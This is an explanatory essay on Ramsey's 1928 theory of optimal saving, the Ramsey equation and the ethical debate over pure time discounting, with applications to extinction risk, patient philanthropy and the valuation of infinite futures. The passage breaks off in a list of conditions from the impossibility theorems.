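# Ramsey's optimal saving problem and the case against pure time discounting

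## Ramsey's question and the saving rule he derived

Ramsey's optimal saving problem is the question of how much of its income a nation ought to save, given that its savings will make later generations richer. People cannot add what they consume today to their capital, meaning the factories, roads, houses and other durable things used to produce income. A generation that consumes more leaves its descendants less to produce with, so choosing how much to save means weighing the welfare of people living now against that of people living later. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey weighed them equally and derived from this a rule for how much to save. Economists later used his framework to plan development in poor countries and to appraise public investment, and since the 1990s they have used it to debate how much the world should spend on limiting climate change.

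Frank Plumpton Ramsey (1903–1930) was a mathematician and philosopher at King's College, Cambridge, who died at 26. He published two papers on economics, on taxation in 1927 and on saving in December 1928, both in the *Economic Journal*, edited by his Cambridge colleague John Maynard Keynes. According to the History News Network, Ramsey told Keynes that writing them was a waste of time because he was busy with much harder work in philosophy. For its 125th anniversary in 2015, the journal commissioned essays on 13 of the most prominent papers in its history, including both of Ramsey's, according to the Conversable Economist's *Tales of Frank Ramsey* (2020).

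Few economists took up the saving paper at first. Keynes admired it greatly but called it "terribly difficult reading for an economist" in an obituary (quoted in the HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*). Ramsey had used the calculus of variations, a method for choosing a whole path over time rather than a single number, and few economists knew it then. Partha Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), doubts that this was the main obstacle, since anyone who wanted to learn the technique could have done so. He blames the Great Depression, which followed soon after publication. Unemployment in Europe and the United States reached about 25 per cent, whereas Ramsey had assumed full employment in order to study the very long run. Interest came after the Second World War, when newly independent countries needed theories of long-run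 development, and by the early 1960s economists were treating the paper as the natural place to start.

Even then, some of them reached his ideas independently. David Cass, one of the founders of modern growth theory, found the 1928 paper only after writing the first chapter of his thesis on the same subject, and later said he was embarrassed. Attanasio retells the story in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. Ramsey was probably less neglected than such stories suggest. In *The Growing of Ramsey's Growth Model*, Duarte (2009) searched the JSTOR archive and concluded that Ramsey was already "awake" in the growth literature before 1950.

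### Utility, and two things one can discount

Utility, in this literature, is a number that measures how well off people are in a period, and economists usually assume it depends on consumption. The units are arbitrary because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the recommendations unchanged. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It falls as consumption rises, so an extra £10 does more for a poor household than for a rich one.

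To discount something is to give it less weight the later it comes, and Ramsey distinguishes discounting money from discounting utility. Suppose someone can borrow and lend at 5 per cent. Then £1 now and £1.05 in a year are worth the same to her, because she can always exchange one for the other. Her discount rate for money is therefore 5 per cent whatever she thinks about the future, but her discount rate for utility may be different. If she expects to be richer next year, an extra pound will add less to her utility then, and that alone can explain why she prefers the pound today, even if she cares about next year's enjoyment as much as this year's.

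Pure time discounting means giving utility less weight just because it comes later. The pure time discount rate, δ (ρ in Ramsey's notation), is the yearly rate at which that weight falls. The consumption discount rate is the yearly rate at which the value of an extra unit of future consumption falls. It can be positive even when δ is zero, because an extra unit adds less to people's utility if they are richer. Ramsey sets δ to zero on moral grounds for his main result and introduces a positive rate only afterwards.

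### The model

A community has a stock of capital K and does an amount of labour L. Together these produce an output F(K, L), which is also the community's income. People consume an amount C of it and save the rest, and what they save adds to the capital:

dK/dt = F(K, L) − C

Here dK/dt is the rate at which capital grows, so it is also the rate of saving. (These are modern symbols, not Ramsey's own.) Consumption gives utility U(C) and work takes some away, V(L), so the net rate of utility is U(C) − V(L). At each moment people work up to the point where the burden of a little more labour equals the utility of what it would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats labour as fixed, on the ground that its disutility adds nothing of substance to the problem. From here on, "utility" means the net figure, U.

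Ramsey is open about how much he has to assume:

- The community goes on for ever, and its numbers, its capacity for enjoyment and its aversion to labour never change.
- Enjoyments and sacrifices at different times do not affect one another, and one can add them up.
- No inventions or improvements in organisation occur, apart from those that the accumulation of wealth itself brings about.
- Later generations have the same motives for saving, so that none of them will selfishly consume what earlier ones put by.
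- No misfortune, such as a war or an earthquake, sweeps the accumulated capital away.

He also leaves aside inequality within a generation and the differences between kinds of goods and kinds of work. He allows foreign trade and borrowing, as long as the nation's debt does not keep growing forever.

The assumption that the community lasts forever is hard to replace with a finite horizon. A planner who considered only the next T years would still have to decide how much capital to leave at the end of them, in case the world carried on. That decision depends on how she values what happens after year T, so she would have to consider the later years anyway.

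### Bliss

With no end date and no discounting, total utility is useless as a guide, because a community that enjoys 3 units of utility a year for ever gets an infinite total, and so does one that enjoys 4. Ramsey instead added up how far utility falls short of a maximum level over time.

Ramsey defines the ceiling by considering, for each stock of capital, the most utility the community could enjoy while keeping that stock constant. This maximum rises with the stock up to a point. It may then stop rising, either because extra capital no longer adds to income or leisure or because people already have all the income and leisure they could enjoy. Or it may keep rising forever toward a finite limit. Ramsey dismisses the possibility that it rises to infinity, on the ground that economic causes alone could never give people more than a certain finite rate of enjoyment. In every case he allows,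 there is a highest rate of utility that the economy can reach or approach, which he calls bliss, or B. Despite its name, bliss may fall well short of the best life anyone can conceive of, if the economy cannot supply that life.

The community's aim is then to make the total shortfall from bliss, added up over all time, as small as possible:

minimise ∫ (B − U) dt, from now to infinity

A community that reaches bliss at some date has no shortfall afterwards, so its total is finite. One that settles for ever at some level below bliss piles up an infinite shortfall. Any plan with a finite total is therefore infinitely better than any plan that gives up on the way, and Ramsey argues that the climb is always possible. Someone who put by £1 in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on would in time accumulate an unlimited amount of capital, while the yearly sacrifice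 shrank towards nothing. (An economy can approach bliss too slowly for the total to be finite, and then the device fails.)

Faster saving brings bliss nearer but makes the present poorer, so it does not follow that the community should save everything it can. The problem is to balance the earlier arrival of bliss against the loss in the present.

### Keynes's argument for the rule

Ramsey derived his rule with calculus, but he credits Keynes with a shorter argument for it. Suppose the community is saving £z a year. If it spends £1 more this year, it gains the marginal utility of consumption, u. But it also saves £1 less, so it will need about 1 + 1/z years, instead of one year, to save the £z it had planned. Everything after that happens as it would have done, but 1/z of a year later. With savings of £300 a year, spending the extra pound delays the whole future by 1/300 of a year, or about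 29 hours.

What does the delay cost? The community still passes through every stage of its climb, so nothing in between is lost. It spends 1/z of a year more at its present level of utility and 1/z of a year less at bliss. The loss is (B − U)/z. If the gain from spending the extra pound were larger than this, the community should spend it; if smaller, it should save more. At the best rate of saving they are equal, u = (B − U)/z, and multiplying both sides by z gives Ramsey's saving rule:

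**z × u = B − U**

In words, saving times marginal utility equals bliss minus present utility.

Ramsey also derives the rule with calculus, by adding up the shortfall over each unit of capital gained on the way to bliss rather than over each moment. Gaining one more unit of capital takes 1/(F − C) units of time, during which the community's utility falls short by B − U, so each unit adds (B − U)/(F − C) to the total shortfall. The community can choose its consumption freely at each level of capital, so this fraction can be minimised separately at every level. Setting its derivative with respect to C equal to zero gives (F − C)u = B − U, which is the same rule, since F − C is the saving z.

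The current rate of interest does not appear in the rule, which Ramsey thought the most remarkable feature of the result. A higher return has two opposing effects on how much a nation should save: each pound saved produces more, but the nation will also become rich sooner without any extra effort. Keynes's argument shows why the two cancel. How long a delay the extra pound causes depends only on how much the community is saving now. The return on capital determines how long the rest of the climb will take, but the delay only makes that climb start later, without changing it. When returns are constant, Ramsey's equations imply that doubling the interest rate halves the time the community takes to get from one level of capital income to another, but leaves unchanged the amount it should save at each level. The economy's productive powers still matter in so far as they determine B, and the result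 breaks down if the interest rate is zero.

For someone with a limited number of years to live, the rule keeps its form but a lower constant replaces B, so he saves less than an immortal community would. If his life is long enough, he saves for part of it and then goes through a period of what Ramsey calls "splashing".

### A family with £500 a year

How much saving does the rule call for? Ramsey offers a set of made-up utilities, "merely as an illustration", for families at different incomes:

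| Family income per year | Total utility |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (bliss) |

Ramsey concludes that a family with £500 should live on about £200 and save about £300. At £200 its utility is 3, which is 5 short of bliss. To find marginal utility, he fits a smooth curve through the utility figures for £150, £200 and £300, U = 13C/300 − C²/15,000 − 3, whose slope at £200 is 1/60. Saving times marginal utility is therefore 300 × 1/60 = 5, which equals the shortfall from bliss.

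Other divisions of the £500 do not satisfy the rule. If the family spent £250, its utility on the same curve would be about 3.7 and its marginal utility 1/100. Saving times marginal utility would then be 2.5, below the shortfall of 4.3, so the last pound spent would add less utility than the family lost through the resulting delay. If it spent £150, the product would be about 8.2, above the shortfall of 6, and the family would be saving too much.

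Ramsey says plainly that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest, in this case 60 per cent of income. The exact figure means little because it comes from invented utilities. The rate is so high because the family gives up utility for a limited time, and in exchange an endless line of descendants reaches bliss earlier.

He then considers what he had left out. Population is likely to grow, which is a reason to save even more. Inventions may raise the level of bliss by creating new needs, which people can satisfy better if they have saved beforehand, but they also make income easier to come by, which makes saving less urgent. The omission that troubles him most is the chance of wars and earthquakes. He points out that assuming a very low rate of interest is not enough to allow for these, because they destroy the principal as well as the interest and may make the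 true return negative.

### Adding a discount rate

In the second part of the paper, Ramsey works out what happens if the community does discount later utility. He insists that the rate be constant, because otherwise generations would disagree about what to do. If the people of 1928 applied a higher rate to the first fifty years than to the years after, they would compare enjoyment in 2000 with enjoyment in 2050 at the lower rate, while the people alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Even at a constant rate of only about 0.7 per cent a year, utility today counts for twice as much as utility a century from now and four times as much as utility in two centuries.

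With discounting, Keynes's shortcut no longer works, because postponing the whole future changes the weight of everything in it. But we can still compare two neighbouring moments. Suppose the community gives up one unit of consumption now and consumes the proceeds a short time Δt later. It loses the marginal utility of a unit today and gains 1 + rΔt units later, where r is the return on capital. Each of those later units is worth the marginal utility at that time, multiplied by 1 − δΔt to discount it at the rate δ. On the best path, neither this move nor its reverse can be an improvement, so the loss must equal the gain. This requires marginal utility to fall over time at the rate r − δ.

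Later economists restate this condition in terms of growth. Let η, the elasticity of marginal utility, be the percentage fall in marginal utility when consumption rises by one per cent. A higher η means more aversion to inequality between rich and poor generations. If consumption grows at the rate g, marginal utility falls at the rate ηg. So ηg = r − δ, or

**r = δ + ηg**

This is the Ramsey equation. Its right-hand side is the consumption discount rate, which has two parts: δ, because people count later utility for less, and ηg, because later people are richer. Suppose δ is zero, η is 2 and consumption grows at 1.5 per cent a year. The consumption discount rate is then 3 per cent, and £1 of consumption a century from now is worth about 5p today. The reduction comes entirely from growth. People a century from now will be consuming about four and a half times as much, so an extra pound will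 benefit them much less, although their utility counts as much as ours because δ is zero.

The return r depends on what the economy can produce, whereas δ and η reflect judgements about whose welfare counts and how much inequality matters. The two sides of the equation may differ in an actual economy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they must be equal along an optimal path, because if r were higher than δ + ηg, the community could do better by consuming a little less now and a little more soon after.

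Writers use the name "Keynes-Ramsey rule" for two different results. The HET Website gives it to the saving rule that Keynes's argument yields, while others give it to this equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "the Ramsey Rule". The saving rule specifies how much to save when δ is zero, the only case in which it holds. The Ramsey equation holds for any δ, but it gives only the rate at which consumption should grow. Infinitely many paths satisfy it, including some on which people accumulate capital for ever and never enjoy it. Picking out the best path requires a further condition to rule out such waste.

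There is a simple case in which one can go all the way to a saving rate. Let r and η be constant, and let all income come from capital, so that income is rK. By the Ramsey equation consumption grows at (r − δ)/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate: if it grew more slowly it would eventually run out, and if it grew faster the community would be saving more than it ever used. A community that saves a share s of its income makes its capital grow at the rate sr. Putting the two growth rates equal gives

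**s = (r − δ)/(ηr)**

With δ at zero this becomes 1/η, and the return drops out once more. An η of 2 means saving half of all capital income, and an η of 4 a quarter. A positive δ lowers the share, by an amount that depends on its size relative to r. If the return is 5 per cent and η is 2, a δ of 1 per cent brings the share down from 50 to 40 per cent, and a δ of 3 per cent brings it down to 20. (The fraction printed in the 1928 paper looks different because it compares saving with the part of capital income that people consume, not with the whole of it. Ramsey also requires η to be greater than 1, since otherwise utility would have no ceiling.)

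Ramsey showed that discounting at the rate δ has the same effect on saving as raising marginal utility to the power r/(r − δ), so that one can "translate our discounting of the future into a discounting of high incomes". If δ is half of r, the power is 2, and the community should save the same amount as one that did not discount but had an η twice as high.

Growth of this kind cannot last if the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. When everyone discounts at the same rate, saving stops once r falls to δ, where the Ramsey equation gives zero growth. Ramsey warns that this may take centuries, or never quite happen, and that the scarcity of capital can meanwhile keep the interest rate far above δ. A high market rate of interest therefore does not prove that people discount later utility heavily. He also considers the opposite case, in which δ is higher than r from the start. Consumption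 then falls every year towards the barest subsistence, while the community uses up all its capital and borrows as much as anyone will lend it.

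## The moral case against discounting, and its use in longtermist economics

Ramsey worked out how a positive δ would affect a nation's saving, but he thought no nation should adopt one. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The remark comes in the middle of his list of simplifying assumptions, and he moves on to inequality in the next paragraph. He gave no argument for this view, so the arguments for it come from other people.

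Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge philosopher whose utilitarianism Ramsey adopted, had already given the main moral argument against discounting. He held that from the universal point of view "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness", a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. What "now" refers to depends on the speaker's position, much as with "here". A year of happiness in 2150 is in the future for us, in the present for whoever enjoys it and in the past for their grandchildren. Someone who weighs everybody's happiness from no particular position therefore has no date to discount from.

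A. C. Pigou, a Cambridge economist of the generation before Ramsey's, explained why people discount the future by writing that "our telescopic faculty is defective", a line that Arrow (1995) quotes alongside Ramsey's in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*. If people are impatient because they underestimate distant pleasures, their impatience is a mistake and is no evidence of what those pleasures are worth. But some people may see their own future clearly and still want the pleasure sooner. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, their impatience counts like any other preference. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts this defence within a life but points out that it fails between generations, because the person who gives up the later pleasure is no longer the person who wanted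 the earlier one.

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that each of the usual reasons for discounting supports discounting something other than time. Forecasts about the far future often fail, but that is a reason to weight effects by their probability, and some remote effects, such as the radioactivity of nuclear waste, are more certain than next year's harvest. Later people may be richer, but the growth term ηg in the Ramsey equation accounts for that, and it would be negative if they were poorer. Money invested today grows, so £1 now can buy more than £1 of benefits later. But this does not make an illness in 2126 less painful, and the returns help the patient only if somebody invests the money and passes it on to her. If most voters discount the future, that bears on whether a government may overrule them, but it does not show that they are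 right. Cowen and Parfit ask the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an enjoyment in her time would outweigh more than 700 million equal ones today.

Ramsey's own illustration was much milder, with utility losing half its weight each century, which implies a rate of about ¾ per cent a year. A widely used scan of his paper reads "3 per cent", but at that rate utility would lose about 95 per cent of its weight in a century. Even small rates can matter a great deal in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple model economy that needs both capital and an exhaustible resource. If δ is positive, consumption on the best path eventually falls to zero, but if δ is zero, consumption can grow without limit.

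People who reject utilitarianism can also object to pure time discounting. John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, found no grounds for it. Simon Caney, another critic, argues that when a person lives affects neither how deserving she is nor how pressing her needs are.

### Favouring the people close to us

Caney's argument leaves open a defence of discounting based on partiality. A father who pays for his daughter's piano lessons when he could have given the money to strangers may favour her because she is his daughter, without thinking that her happiness is worth more than theirs or that she deserves it more. Perhaps a generation may favour itself and its children in the same way.

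Arrow defended δ along these lines in 1995 and returned to the subject in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1996). He accepted that an impartial observer would treat all generations alike, but thought this would require more saving than anyone could reasonably ask. He argued that people also have obligations to themselves, so each generation may give its own utility full weight and that of every later generation somewhat less. The weight drops once, between the present generation and the next, and then stays constant. Arrow cites a survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney in which people gave benefits a century from now hardly more weight than benefits two centuries from now.

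He recovered a constant rate in another way. No generation controls what later ones do with the capital it leaves them, so saving becomes a game between generations, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had analysed in 1968. Suppose that whatever one generation passes on quadruples before the next receives it thirty years later, and that η is 2. If every generation gave all generations equal weight, each would pass on half of its capital. If each instead gives all later generations half the weight it gives itself, then in equilibrium each passes on about 42 per cent. A planner with a constant δ of about 1.1 per cent a year would pass on the same share.

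Arrow based a positive δ on this result. But nobody in the example believes 1.1 per cent is the right rate. Each generation wants its successors to pass on half, and each would be better off, even by standards that favour itself, if every generation, including itself, passed on 45 per cent. The constant rate results when generations cannot bind one another, and that is a poor reason for a government to aim for it.

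The other version of the defence appeals to family. Nicholas Stern called it the only ethical argument for a positive δ with some traction, and Andreas Mogensen (2022) develops it in *The only ethical argument for positive δ* under the name "discounting for kinship". The next generation includes our children, nephews and nieces, the one after that includes our grandchildren, and our ties weaken with each later generation. So we are permitted to care somewhat less about each generation than about the one before.

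Parfit had replied that this cannot support a constant rate, because only the extra concern beyond what we owe to everyone fades with distance. The concern we owe to everyone remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At 1.5 per cent a year, utility in 500 years has 1/1,710 of its present weight. Anyone who accepted that figure would have to value a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen's 2019 working paper of the same title describes this as an excessive degree of clan loyalty. He suggests there that the weight should never drop below 1/500. A constant rate of 1.5 per cent reaches that minimum after about 417 years, and from then on δ would have to be zero.

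Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must decline. Ramsey had insisted on a constant rate because otherwise generations would disagree about what to do. Mogensen sees nothing irrational in such disagreement, since inconsistency is a fault in a single person's plans and successive generations are different people with different relatives. This seems to answer the charge of irrationality, but a practical difficulty remains, because a government that plans for 2150 using a declining rate can foresee that its successors will want to change the plan.

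A government also needs one rate for everybody, and kinship does not provide it. Most people in rich countries are no more closely related to the people living in poor countries now than to those who will live there in the future. Kinship therefore gives them no reason to favor people who would benefit from clinics there now over people born there later who would benefit from emissions cuts.

Mogensen answers by considering what all living people may do together. He imagines two women, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save two of three drowning people, but only if they cooperate. One of the three is Hiroko's son, one is Nadezhda's daughter, and the third is a stranger to both. Together the women have most reason to save the two children, although neither alone has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, humanity as a whole might favour the next generation, who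 are its children. That could give a world climate policy a shared, declining discount rate. The argument is weaker for a national treasury, because present and future foreigners are equally strangers to the nation. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to the "world community" and how a group comes to have reasons that none of its members has.

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, reports the reply of several philosophers that valuing future utility equally does not oblige anyone to maximise the total. A simpler way to accommodate partiality is therefore to keep δ at zero when judging how good an outcome is, and separately permit people to put themselves first. This seems the better way to put the partial view, because it limits what a generation has to give up without counting later people's lives for less.

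Beard and Kaczmarek go beyond kinship in defending a time preference. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, they appeal to special duties, equality, and the contingency of future people's existence. They hold that these considerations are tied to our position in space and time, a claim Cowen and Parfit would deny.

### Ramsey's talk of 1925

Three years before the paper, Ramsey spoke as if the far future hardly mattered. In an after-dinner talk on 28 February 1925 to the Apostles, a secret discussion society in Cambridge, he said that he drew his picture of the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits, and that he applied the same perspective to time. One day the world would cool and everything would die, he said, but that was a long way off, and "its present value at compound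 interest is almost nothing".

Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, lists three explanations. Ramsey may have changed his mind by 1928, or he may have put on his "Sunday-best clothes" for a journal. Arrow leans towards the second explanation, describing the Ramsey of the talk as "in a less moral mode". The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggested the third, that Ramsey gave the Apostles his personal discount rate and the *Economic Journal* a public one. Dasgupta finds Akao's explanation entirely convincing.

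The talk fits Akao's reading. Ramsey was describing how the world looked to him, and he added that the present is no less valuable because the future is blank, a claim that has no bearing on how much a nation should save. The 1928 paper also lets individuals discount their own futures at various rates. Ramsey could consider discounting the future a weakness of the imagination and still admit to doing it himself.

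### The chance of extinction

As the one exception to his principle, Sidgwick allowed that the interests of future people might count for less to the extent that it is uncertain whether any human beings will exist. Most people who reject pure time discounting accept a positive δ for this reason.

Suppose that in every year humanity has the same small probability δ of ending, given that it has survived so far. The chance that it survives to year t is then e^(−δt), and the expected total of utility is

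∫ e^(−δt) U dt, from now to infinity

A planner who discounted for time at the rate δ would maximise the same expression, so the Ramsey equation is unchanged. The weight on utility in 2126 is now the probability that anyone will be alive then. If people are alive, their utility counts in full. Adding up the survival probabilities over all time gives the expected length of the future, 1/δ years.

| Extinction rate per year | Chance of surviving a century | Expected future |
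|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 years |
| 0.75% | 47% | 133 years |
| 1.5% | 22% | 67 years |

Stern used 0.1 per cent in his work on climate change. To defend a δ of 1.5 per cent on these grounds alone, one would have to believe that humanity can expect to survive only 67 more years.

People can also change an extinction rate, but they cannot change pure time preference in the same way. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, build on this. In an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the Ramsey equation to human extinction. He leaves out the growth term ηg, which reflects the smaller benefit of an extra pound to richer people, because being richer does not make future people's lives worth less. He also rejects pure time preference, which leaves only the catastrophe rate. Since that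 rate may fall over time, the discount rate should not be treated as constant.

Uncertainty about the rate makes the expected future longer than the average rate implies. Someone who thinks 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent a year equally likely should expect 5,050 years, the average of 100 and 10,000. Averaging the two rates first would give about 200.

The value of lowering extinction risk depends on how long the reduction lasts. Permanently halving an annual risk of 0.1 per cent doubles humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to 2,000. Removing all risk for one century and then returning to 0.1 per cent adds only 100 years, because humanity would be certain to survive the century and would still have an expected 1,000 years ahead of it at the end. The gain is 100 years whatever the annual rate is.

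David Thorstad bases an objection on this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He argues that people who think the risk is high and will stay high have much less reason than they suppose to value a temporary reduction. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next hundred years, and his case depends on the risk falling if humanity gets through that period, as he expects. If the risk afterwards were 0.01 per cent a year, removing the one-in-six chance would add about 1,700 expected years. Most of that value depends on the fall in risk, which Thorstad doubts we have good grounds to expect.

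### Growth, safety and survival

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell offer one reason to expect it. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they let the extinction rate depend on technology and on how much a society gives up for safety. One can see the mechanism in a simple version. Technology, A, grows steadily and sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a share x of this, so that C = Ax, and forgoes the rest to keep them safe. The extinction rate is

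δ = kA^α x^β, with k constant and β greater than α

More advanced technology is more dangerous for a given x. But because β is greater than α, a society that held its consumption constant as technology advanced would become safer.

Suppose the planner raises x by one per cent. Consumption rises by one per cent, which is worth one per cent of Cu, where u is again marginal utility. The extinction rate rises by β per cent, at a cost of β per cent of δV, where V is the value of the whole future that extinction would destroy. At the best choice the gain and the cost are equal:

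**Cu = βδV**

While people are poor, u is so high that the planner lets them consume everything, and the extinction rate rises with technology. Once they are richer, u has fallen but V is still large, so the planner begins to hold consumption back. With η at 2, doubling consumption cuts u to a quarter and Cu to a half, so for a given V the extinction rate must halve too. If α is 1 and β is 2, this happens each time technology improves eightfold, with x falling to a quarter. If technology grows exponentially and η is above 1, δ eventually falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving forever. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this rise and fall in risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for pollution, which rises and then falls as countries get richer.

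Pure time discounting would lower the value that the planner assigns to V in this equation. At a given level of consumption, halving V doubles the extinction rate she is willing to accept.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that faster technological growth usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run, even if it raises the risk for some decades, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and become rich and safe earlier. If the extinction rate depends only on the level of technology, growing twice as fast halves the time spent at every level, which would raise the chance of long-run survival from 80 per cent to about 89 per cent.

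The main objection is that no such planner exists. Competing firms and governments would bear only a small part of the harm from extinction, so they have reason to choose a much higher x than the planner would. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that sufficiently bad policy reverses their conclusion. The conclusion can also fail when the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from living with it afterwards, since faster growth then makes the same dangerous experiments happen closer together in time.

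### Patient donors and Ramsey's two classes

Donors who do not discount for time face a related choice between giving now and investing to give later. Trammell studies this choice in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021) and in other work on patient philanthropy. Such a donor can earn a return that reflects other people's impatience. By the Ramsey equation, her spending and her fund should both grow at the rate (r − δ)/η. If the return is 5 per cent, η is 2 and her δ is 0.1 per cent, she spends 2.55 per cent of the fund each year and it grows by 2.45 per cent. A donor with a δ of 3 per cent spends 4 per cent, and his fund grows by 1 per cent. If they start with equal sums, after 200 years her fund is about 18 times as large as his, and she gives away nearly 12 times as much a year.

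When both donors care about the same cause, the patient donor has even more reason to wait, because the impatient one will fund it now anyway. In the simplest settings Trammell considers, the patient donor spends nothing at first and the impatient one spends nothing later.

Ramsey ended the 1928 paper by applying the same mechanism to a whole society. He supposed that families live for ever and that each discounts at its own constant rate, δ. In equilibrium, every family with a δ below the interest rate must have reached bliss, since otherwise its consumption would still be rising. Every family with a δ above the interest rate must be at bare subsistence, since otherwise its consumption would still be falling. Society is then divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence ...". Even families with similar discount rates can end up at opposite extremes,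 as with rates of 2.9 and 3.1 per cent when the interest rate is 3 per cent.

Trammell's donors plan to spend their wealth on other people, so they would not have to leave anyone at subsistence. But like Ramsey's families, they need an endless life and a constant δ. Ramsey also considered people who start with nothing, take no interest in their heirs and use up their savings before they die. The patient ones save more when young, but nobody accumulates wealth across generations.

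A charitable fund falls somewhere between these cases. Its trustees die, their successors may have other aims, and governments can tax or seize it. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the fund will stop serving its purpose, the donor should add this to her δ and spend 3.55 per cent a year instead of 2.55. If she agrees with Ord that the danger of extinction is concentrated in the coming century, she has a further reason to give early, because money spent in 200 years would be too late to reduce that danger.

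## Whether an endless future can be valued without discounting

As Ramsey saw, total utility cannot rank endless futures. The streams (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) of utility per generation both sum to infinity, although the second is better at every date. Discounting makes the totals finite. If each generation counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, they are 100 and 200. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, describes this as one of the standard motivations for pure time discounting. People who think there is no other way to add up an endless future can accept discounting for this reason without believing that later lives matter less.

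### When summing shortfalls works

Ramsey instead added up shortfalls from bliss, the highest rate of utility the economy can reach or approach. He asserted that the total shortfall "is (or can be made) finite". Whether it is finite depends on how fast the shortfall shrinks. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 2, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, although its terms also shrink towards zero.

With a constant return on capital, r, and η above 1, the shortfall from bliss shrinks fast enough for its total over an endless future to be finite. Suppose utility is −1/C, so that η is 2 and bliss is zero. If r is 5 per cent and δ is zero, consumption on the best path grows by 2.5 per cent a year and the shortfall, 1/C, shrinks at the same rate. The total is then 40 times the present yearly shortfall. In general the shortfall shrinks at the rate r(η − 1)/η, which falls to zero as η approaches 1.

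When η equals 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which has no ceiling, so there is no bliss level to measure from. The formula for the best saving share, 1/η when all income comes from capital, gives 100 per cent, which would mean nobody ever consumes anything. At a 5 per cent return, a community that saves 60 per cent of its income consumes less at first than one that saves 50 per cent. It catches up in consumption after about 45 years, and after about 89 years its total utility since the start is permanently higher. Saving 70 per cent eventually beats saving 60 in the same way. No plan is best, because any share below 100 per cent can be improved on by a higher one.

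The method can also fail when bliss exists. Suppose output equals the cube root of capital and utility is again −1/C. Ramsey's rule sets saving times marginal utility equal to the shortfall from bliss, which here is 1/C. Marginal utility is 1/C², so saving must equal C, and the community saves half its income for ever. Yet a community that saved only a third would consume more at every date, a third more at the start and about 9 per cent more in the distant future. The rule fails because consumption can grow only about as fast as the square root of time, which makes the total shortfall infinite on every path, so it cannot be minimised.

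Sukhamoy Chakravarty raised this kind of objection in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that relying on Ramsey's condition alone can lead to absurd results, because even the sum of shortfalls may not be finite.

### A cake for endless generations

The mathematician David Gale devised a simpler case in which no best plan exists. An endless line of generations must share a cake that neither grows nor spoils. Since marginal utility falls with consumption, moving a little cake from a larger slice to a smaller one raises total utility, so no unequal division can be best. But the only way to divide a finite cake equally among infinitely many generations is to give each of them nothing, which is the worst possible division.

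Discounting does pick out a best plan. With logarithmic utility and a δ of 1 per cent a year, people should eat 1 per cent of the remaining cake each year, and after 500 years the yearly slice is less than a hundredth of the first. But wanting an answer is a weak reason to give later generations less weight, and one could equally conclude that the problem has no best solution without discounting, just as there is no largest number.

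### Comparing running totals

In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Tjalling Koopmans separated whether a best path exists from whether its total utility is finite. Under the overtaking criterion, one future is better than another if, from some date on, its running total of utility stays ahead. For example, (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, …) is better than (1, 1, 1, …) because its running total is behind for the first seven generations, level at the eighth and ahead from the ninth onwards.

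If the totals are finite and different, the criterion ranks plans in the same order as their totals. Koopmans also identified a standard growth model in which the criterion gives the same answer as Ramsey's method. It does not produce a best plan for the cake or for logarithmic utility, because in those cases every plan is overtaken by another.

It also leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The running totals of (3, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …) are 3, 3, 7, 7, 11, 11, …, and those of (2, 2, 2, …) are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, …, so each stream is ahead in every other period, forever. Treating such pairs as equally good would not solve the problem. If the first generation in the first stream had 3.5 instead of 3, the lead would still alternate, so the improved stream would also count as equal to (2, 2, 2, …) and therefore as no better than the original.

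### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Economists have asked whether any method could rank every pair of streams. They usually want it to satisfy some of these conditions:

- Equal treatment: exchanging the utilities of two generations makes no difference.
- Respect for every improvement, which economists call the Pareto condition: if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off, the future is better.
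- Continuity: a sufficiently small change in everyone's utility does not reverse a strict ranking.
- A numerical index: each stream gets an ordinary number, and better streams get higher ones.

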